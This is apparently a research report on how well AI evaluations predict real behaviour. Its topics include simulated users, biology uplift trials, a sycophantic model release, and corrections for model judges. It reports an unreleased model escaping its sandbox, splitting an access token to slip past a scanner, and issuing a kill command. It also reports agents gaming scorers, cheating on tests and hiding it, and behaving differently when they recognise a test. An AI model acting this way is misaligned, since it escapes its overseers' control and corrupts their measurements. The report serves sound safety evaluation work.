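In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Agents did better with simulated users than with real people on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on the hardest ones. These errors can cancel out in an overall score. For example, an agent might succeed on 70% of moderate tasks and 40% of hard ones with real people, but 80% and 30% with simulated users. With equal numbers of moderate and hard tasks, the average would be 55% in both cases.

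The simulators were also least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A developer who validated a simulator on a mostly white American group could therefore misjudge how well the agent serves other customers.

#### Can training on real conversations help?

Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants, using conversations about 237 of the exam questions, and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how well four methods predicted real people's accuracy on each new question. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and the error is the average difference between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points.

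| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
| Model alone, own words | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user, trained | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Training improved the simulator considerably. Before training, it seldom made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated their accuracy. The untrained simulator also correlated less with people's results than the exam in which the model answers in its own words without a user. For Llama, even the trained simulator was only slightly better than that exam. Developers who add a simulated user to make a test more realistic should check that the new test predicts people's results better than the simpler one it replaces.

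### Dangerous knowledge and laboratory work

In biology, evaluators worry about users who are trying to cause harm, and they can't recruit a representative group of such people. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark mentioned earlier, involves no users. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. The designers first worked out how someone might develop the means of an attack, then wrote questions about problems that person could face.

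The questions cover knowledge related to the most dangerous information, rather than the information itself, because publishing that information would help attackers. A model that does badly on these questions probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, and the designers present evidence that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use.

The opposite inference, that a high score means a model is dangerous, is much weaker. The model may know related facts but not the dangerous ones, or it may know the right procedure but be unable to teach it to someone with no laboratory experience.

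*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

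The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are far too few for a precise comparison. The results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

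The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without, but fewer people finished than they expected. To get more out of the data, they fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. It estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The statistical model gives a 95% probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and a probability of about 86% that access improves the chance of success at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

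Other results also point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 individual steps.

#### Why the exams may overstate the risk

Leading models already outperform experts on several written tests of biology, so one might have expected a much larger effect. Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the difference arises because experts write the exam questions in precise technical language and can recognise a bad answer, while novices often can't do either. In the DNA task, the models frequently recommended wrong sequences and materials, and participants with models requested the correct materials no more often than those without.

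Some of the work is also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants may also have used the models badly. For example, four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, heavier users were no more successful at growing cells.

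The trial tested whether novices could turn a model's knowledge into success in the laboratory, which exams like WMDP don't measure. For these models and novices, that was much harder than one would expect from the scores. The researchers had chosen their models using other biology benchmarks, so the trial didn't test WMDP itself.

#### What the trial can't exclude

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models had no effect, because the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The statistical model's estimates for that sequence range from 0.69 to 2.35 times the success rate without language models. If 6.6% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, between about 4.6% and 15.5% would succeed with a language model. A rate of 15.5% would matter a great deal if even a few of the people who succeeded wanted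 to cause harm.

Newer models could also be more useful than those in the trial, most of which were available by June 2025. GPT-5 arrived partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, so more skilled users might have done better, as might people with specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

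In other respects, the trial was easier than the real task. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain restricted materials. They did the steps separately, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. Someone who passed all the tasks wouldn't necessarily be able to carry out a complete project. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show what a determined group could do with a later model.

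### A trial with real users that measured the wrong thing

Pre-release checks can mislead developers even when real people take part. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what each of the company's checks had indicated:

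- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one. They seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

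OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Unlike the exams and simulations, the A/B test involved real users with problems of their own. But it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which were only proxies for whether the model served its users well. People often enjoy flattery, so a high rating could be a sign that the model was flattering them.

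OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. It believes this weakened the influence of the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to catching the problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and OpenAI suspects that together they made the model sycophantic, which separate tests of each change couldn't have shown.

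The expert testers came closest to identifying the fault, but a single case can't establish how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI gives no figures for how often its testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. Even so, ignoring a vague warning can harm many people, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The company now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them directly.

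### A model that kept trying

A limited release inside a company can reveal failures that earlier tests were too short to expose. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an unreleased model that can work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they run in. The new model often kept looking for a way around those limits, and OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured this behavior.

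In one case, OpenAI staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. They told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which said to submit results on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and submitted its work publicly. Other participants copied the method before OpenAI could withdraw it. Older models given the same conflicting instructions had given up on the submission, so a test that ended after a few failed attempts would not have revealed the problem.

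In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a code that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. A monitor that checks one action at a time can easily miss this, because each step may look harmless.

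OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI repeated a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and said in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

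OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those incidents in mind, so the repeated situations are a favourable test. The company also graded the missed actions itself. One was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it could run.

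## What happens when a system is trained against a check or recognises a test?

A check usually becomes less informative once developers train a system to pass it. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently during it than in actual use. In both cases, a good result can mean that the failures now happen where the evaluators can't see them.

### When the check becomes the target

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad. The model judge detects 80 of these but misses the other 20 because they rely on an outdated dose limit that the judge also uses. For simplicity, assume the judge never flags a sound answer. The developers now train the assistant by rewarding every answer the judge passes.

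If the assistant learns to correct all 80 of the errors that the judge detects, its failure rate falls from 10% to 2%. The judge's detection rate also falls, from 80% to zero, because only the errors it misses are left. An evaluator who still assumes the old detection rate would divide zero flags by 0.8 and conclude that the assistant makes no mistakes.

Training can also make the hidden group larger, because it rewards any answer that passes, whether or not it is right. When a customer asks whether she can take two medicines together, the assistant might learn to quote an accurate sentence about the dose of each instead of answering her. The judge passes the answer because nothing in it contradicts the leaflets, and the customer may take both medicines. The table shows what happens if 30 of the 80 errors turn into evasions like this, and the assistant then starts to evade 60 questions it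 used to answer properly.

| | Bad answers the judge detects | Bad answers it misses | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Training corrects all 80 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Training corrects 50 and disguises 30 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| The habit spreads to 60 sound answers | 0 | 110 | 0% |

In the last row, the assistant gives more bad answers than it did before training, and the judge still reports none. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It can happen even when the target is honesty. According to *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

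### How far a proxy and its target drift apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in reward models, which are models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores to train chatbots. Tracking what people really thought at every stage would have required a very large number of human judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The experiment had four steps:

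1. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the better one in each.
2. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score. One method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards high-scoring answers. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.
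4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score follows the formula:

G = D(α − βD)

Here, G is the gain in the gold score, and D measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. D is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The values of α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks when D is α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 0.9 when D is 3 and returns to zero when D is 6. With reinforcement learning, the gain is D(α − β log D), which also rises and then falls.

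Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels reduced the problem. A larger language model didn't make it worse, but they tried only two sizes.

They suggest two main reasons for the gap between the proxy and gold scores. A proxy's score is partly noise, so choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for luck. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the proxy's gain is real. This noise would slow the gold score's rise but wouldn't make it fall. The fall more likely comes from patterns that hold for ordinary answers but not for extreme ones. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the optimised model may keep adding words after they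 stop helping.

The study's main limitation is that its gold standard was itself a model. The study measured how far the proxies' scores drifted from the gold model's, but not how far the gold model's preferences differed from what people want. The proxies and the gold model may also have shared mistakes, so the drift from human preferences could be larger than the study measured. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might stop holding once models could.

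Later work has clarified how the amount of human feedback limits safe training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Doubling the useful K requires squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, and raises the gain by only about 41%.

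The formula fits their results closely, but their gold standard is again a model. Aouad and colleagues also cite research that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Other researchers have reduced the damage by combining several reward models.

### Agents that exploit the scorer

Current agents can cheat on evaluations in ways that the models of 2022 could not. The UK's AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers, while others probed the evaluation software. When the institute asked the models about their behaviour, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

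Cheating can greatly inflate a benchmark score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks by the security company Dreadnode. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating, and one found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the difference is that Dreadnode also counted failed attempts and searches that only showed an intention to find the answer.

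When METR (2026) tried to estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR's standard method treats them as failures and gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Treating them as successes gives more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving them out gives about 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remain for several of the most informative long tasks.

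The 270-hour figure includes work the model didn't do. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. It could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models.

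#### CheatBench

CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, deliberately gives agents opportunities to cheat. Each task sets an expectation of honest work, includes a clue that leads to a shortcut, and defines a specific action that counts as cheating. In one task, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the file's metadata points to another file with the reference coordinates. The agent isn't penalised for noticing the clue, but trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating.

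The benchmark has ten categories, ranging from mathematical proofs and protein design to board games and software repair. The sycophancy score measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views. An agent's overall score is the average of its ten category scores. Overall scores for nine agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Before the researchers added Opus 5.5, the lowest score was 48.2%, as reported in Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). The averages hide large differences between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, cheated in every knowledge-work task but in only 2% of board games.

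These scores don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. In several tasks, honest work can't succeed. In one, the agent has to count the pieces of a jigsaw, but the checker accepts only a planted number and rejects the true count, so the agent is tempted to cheat after its honest answers have failed. The definition of cheating is also strict, and in many tasks it includes reading the opening lines of a forbidden file, even if the agent never uses them.

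The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the result. Across the nine categories other than sycophancy, Muse Spark 1.3's average rate was 41.6% with its developer's software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. A company that runs the model in its own software can't assume either figure applies.

### Is the task to blame?

Some apparent cheating comes from faulty tasks or unclear instructions. Goodhart Labs, which tests AI agents for cheating, asked agents that could access a chess engine to show that they could beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". No agent can beat such programs through its own play, so it's unclear what the evaluators wanted. Phan and colleagues repeated the test but changed that sentence to ask about chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero, with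 20 games in each condition.

They also added a short reminder to the prompts in CheatBench. The table shows the average score across the ten categories.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
| With a reminder to do its own work | 79.6% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% |
| With a reminder not to cheat | 58.9% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% |

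GPT-6 Astra seems to have cheated mostly when the prompt didn't mention honesty, whereas Gemini cheated often whatever the prompt said. Kouremetis also found that the effect of instructions varied by model. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four of the 22 models cheated more under some instructions.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* points out that the UK institute's tasks had clear rules, so unclear wording can't explain all the cheating. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. A faulty task can also lead to dangerous behaviour. When the UK institute accidentally set a task that couldn't be solved, one model ran code on an outside service and tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems.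 Help Net Security reports that the model did no damage.

The reply works much better as a defence of the model's character than of its score. An unclear prompt may excuse an agent that copies an answer, but the copied answer is still no evidence that the agent can do the work. The same is true when a model passes an unfair coding test from memory.

### Why recognising a test matters

An evaluator who sees a model behave well in a thousand tests would normally expect it to behave well in use. That inference is weaker if the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that is careful only during tests could produce the same test results as one that is always careful.

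Suppose a model believes it is in a test in a share r of test runs and a share u of comparable real tasks. It misbehaves at a rate h when it believes this, and at a rate k when it doesn't. The failure rate is then rh + (1 − r)k in tests and uh + (1 − u)k in use, so:

failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (r − u)(k − h)

If a model believes it is being tested in 70% of tests and 10% of real tasks, and it fails 1% of the time when it believes this and 5% of the time when it doesn't, it will fail in 2.2% of tests and 4.6% of real tasks. The two failure rates would be the same if the model couldn't distinguish tests from real tasks, or if its belief didn't affect its behaviour. An evaluator who knows only how often a model recognises tests therefore can't calculate how much its failure rate in tests differs from its failure rate in real tasks.

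OpenAI finds that its models get better at recognising tests with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A test that one generation doesn't recognise may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model recognised a test in transcripts of its automated safety audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos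 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A model might have become more careful in some transcripts and less careful in others.

Counting only the times a model mentions a test can also mislead. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied open models and found that a model's internal representation of being in a test can differ from what it writes. They also altered the models' internal activity directly, which is called steering. In the Olmo models, whose training stages are public, the internal signs of recognition were present before fine-tuning, grew during fine-tuning on example answers, and then stayed stable, but the effects of steering kept growing at each later stage.

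Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, in a test of dangerous abilities. The test would then understate how dangerous the model is.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

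Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae reports that the models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real runs.

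The result seemed to depend on how the models interpreted the test's purpose. When they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as a trap. But the researchers didn't assign these interpretations at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways. They also caution that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

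CheatBench's evidence has a similar weakness. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they voiced a suspicion that the task was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. Suspicion therefore doesn't reliably prevent cheating, but these figures can't establish that it causes cheating. An agent that finds the opportunity to cheat planted in a task is more likely to suspect a test, and it also has a chance to cheat.

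Changing what a model believes about a task, while keeping the task the same, is a more direct way to measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer peralice describes starting a prompt with a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. The line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave honestly. Still, the result suggests that recognising a test can have a large effect on one model and almost none on its immediate predecessor.

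Very low cheating rates are hard to interpret. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low figure may well reflect real progress, but it could also mean that the model has learned to recognise planted temptations or to hide what it does. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that reinforcement learning may inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*).

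METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

A model that rarely cheats when a benchmark plants opportunities to cheat may still do so on other tasks. Fable 5.2 cheated in close to 0% of runs in nearly every environment of Goodhart Labs' own benchmark, but when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer, it exploited the flaws.

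## How is the gap between a proxy and direct testing measured?

Evaluators measure the gap by grading the same sample of outputs twice, once with the proxy and once with the reference standard. Comparing the verdicts gives the proxy's detection rate and false-alarm rate, which evaluators can use to correct its score on outputs nobody has reviewed. The correction holds only while those rates stay the same. In the earlier example, training the pharmacy's assistant to satisfy its judge reduced the judge's detection rate from 80% to zero, so the staff would have to measure that rate again.

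### Grading the same outputs twice

Suppose the staff want to check the judge against pharmacists. They could do it in four steps:

1. The judge grades 1,000 answers to real customers' questions.
2. The staff draw one random sample from the answers it passed and another from those it flagged.
3. Pharmacists grade the sampled answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The passes and flags reach them in a mixed order, since a pile of flagged answers would give the verdicts away.
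4. The staff compare the two verdicts on each answer and weight the results by the real numbers of passes and flags.

The weights matter because the sample doesn't contain passes and flags in their real proportions, as in the audit of the data-analysis judge. Suppose the judge passes 875 answers and flags 125, and the pharmacists review 100 of each. They find 2 bad answers among the passes and 64 among the flags. Each reviewed pass stands for 8.75 answers and each reviewed flag for 1.25, so about 90% of all answers are sound. Without weights, the staff would conclude that only 67% are sound.

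The staff could instead have the judge grade one set of answers and the pharmacists another, then compare the two pass rates. This comparison is less precise because one set may happen to be harder. If 90% of answers are good, and the judge detects 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, two separate samples of 200 measure the gap in pass rates to within about 6 percentage points, while a single sample of 200 graded by both measures it to within 3.5. Separate samples also can't show which answers the judge misgraded. The pass rates here differ by only 2.5 points (87.5% and 90%), but the judge misgrades 65 of every 1,000 answers.

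### Why reviewing only the passes isn't enough

Reviewing only the outputs that pass shows how many bad ones will reach users, but it doesn't measure the judge's detection rate or the assistant's overall accuracy. Suppose the pharmacists read all 875 passed answers and find 20 bad ones. That is 2.3% of passed answers, which may be all they need to know to decide whether to release them. But they still don't know how many of the 125 flagged answers are bad. If all of them are, the judge's detection rate is 86% and the assistant is right 85.5% of the time. If none are, the detection rate is zero and the assistant is right 98% of the time. METR's main comparison lacked the same kind of data, so METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests.

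Reviewing only the flagged cases causes the opposite problem. A security team that investigates every alarm learns how many were false, but not how many attacks it missed.

The usual statistical methods, such as those in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), assume that the choice of outputs for human review doesn't depend on the judge's verdict or the true answer. Evaluators can still review flagged outputs more often than passed ones if they know how often they sampled each group and weight the results accordingly, but weighting can't correct for a group they never sampled.

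### Correcting the pass rate

Let θ be the true success rate, the share of outputs that are sound. The check passes 1 − a of the sound outputs and 1 − d of the failing ones, so its expected pass rate, p, is:

p = θ(1 − a) + (1 − θ)(1 − d)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − d) + θ(d − a). Solving for θ then gives:

θ = (p + d − 1) / (d − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the pharmacy's judge, p is 0.875, d is 0.8 and a is 0.05, so θ is 0.675 / 0.75, or 90%.

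*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to model judges. Its q₀ is d, the share of incorrect answers that the judge marks incorrect, and its q₁ is 1 − a, the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct. In the paper's main example, d is 0.7 and a is 0.1, so a system with an observed pass rate of 60% actually succeeds 50% of the time. The table shows the raw score for other systems with the same judge.

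| True success rate | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

This judge's raw score overstates the success rate of systems that succeed less than 75% of the time and understates it for systems above that level. The threshold is the value of θ at which false passes and false alarms are equally common, (1 − d) / (1 − d + a), which is 0.3 / 0.4 here. The judge also multiplies every difference between systems by d − a, or 0.6, so a system that improves from 50% to 60% gains only six points on the raw score.

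The correction sometimes gives an impossible answer. With this judge, a raw pass rate of 95% would imply a success rate of 108%, because even a flawless system should get only about 90% from a judge that wrongly flags a tenth of sound outputs. Such a result means that the sample was unusual or that the assumed error rates are wrong for this system.

### How precise is the corrected figure?

Evaluators have to estimate d and a from a limited number of reviewed outputs, and any error in those estimates carries over into θ. Let n be the number of outputs that only the judge grades, m₀ the number of failing outputs in the calibration set, and m₁ the number of sound ones. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

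[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² d(1 − d)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (d − a)²

The first term in the square brackets reflects the limited number of judged outputs, the second uncertainty about d, and the third uncertainty about a. Dividing by (d − a)² increases all three. Suppose Lee and colleagues' example judge grades 1,000 outputs and passes 60%, and the calibration set has 100 outputs of each kind. The three terms are then 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225, and their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.00275. The square root is 5.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 50% plus or minus 10 points.

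An interval calculated from the raw score alone would be 60% plus or minus 3 points, which looks far more precise but doesn't include the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true success rates. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at all 21 rates.

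The calibration set may take more work to build than its size suggests, because nobody knows which outputs are failing until someone reviews them. If half are failing, people have to review about 200 outputs to find 100 that fail and 100 that pass. If a tenth are failing, they have to review about 1,000. Reviewing only the outputs that the judge flagged would be faster, but every failure in the set would then be one the judge had already caught, so its detection rate would look like 100%. Reviewers could plant failures instead, but these may be easier or harder for the judge to detect than real ones.

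### When does a judge save labelling?

The people who review the calibration set could instead use their verdicts to estimate the success rate directly. With 200 randomly chosen outputs and a true rate of 50%, the margin of error would be plus or minus 7 points, compared with 10 points if they used the same labels to correct the judge. Having the judge grade a million more outputs would reduce the 10 points only to about 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

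A more accurate judge can reverse the result. Lee and colleagues calculated when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If it is equally accurate on sound and failing outputs, it must be right more than about 85% of the time to do better at any success rate. A judge that is right 90% of the time does better when the true success rate is between 17% and 83%, and one that is right 95% of the time does better between 6% and 94%. When the true success rate is near 0% or 100%, a small human sample is quite precise, and the judge's errors matter more.

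Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction wastes some of the evidence from a random calibration set. It uses the human labels to measure the judge's errors, but ignores what they directly indicate about the success rate. Prediction-powered inference uses both. Let h be the share of the reviewed outputs that people pass, pᵣ the share of those same outputs that the judge passes, and p the judge's pass rate on the rest. The estimate is:

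θ = h + λ(p − pᵣ)

Suppose pharmacists review 200 answers chosen at random and pass 88% of them. The judge passes 86% of the same answers but 87.5% of the others. The reviewed answers were probably a little harder than average, so the estimate should be slightly higher than 88%. If λ is 1, as in the original method, the estimate rises by the full 1.5-point difference, to 89.5%. If λ is 0, the judge has no influence and the estimate stays at 88%. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimize the estimate's variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

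The table applies the formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper to the earlier example, in which the judge's d is 0.7, its a is 0.1, and the true success rate is 50%. Each method that uses the judge has 200 human labels and 1,000 outputs that only the judge has graded.

| Method | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±10.3 |
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±6.8 |
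| PPI++, λ = 0.52 | ±5.7 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also show that no standard method can do better than PPI++ when the verdicts are pass or fail.

They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They used a tenth of the votes as human labels (between 41 and 49 for each pair) and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave widths of 27 to 30 points. But by the standard formula, the human labels alone would give widths of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges don't seem to have saved any labelling. Both models were poor judges for this task, with d − a between 0.14 and 0.46.

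#### When the calibration set is unrepresentative

Prediction-powered inference can be inaccurate when the share of failures in the calibration set differs from the share in the outputs in use. Suppose the pharmacy has an old calibration set with equal numbers of good and bad answers. On those answers, the judge's pass rate is 57.5% and the true rate is 50%, so the judge appears to overstate success by 7.5 points. Subtracting 7.5 points from its current pass rate of 87.5% gives 80%, although the true rate is 90%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 90%, because it uses only d and a, which don't depend on the share of bad answers in the set.

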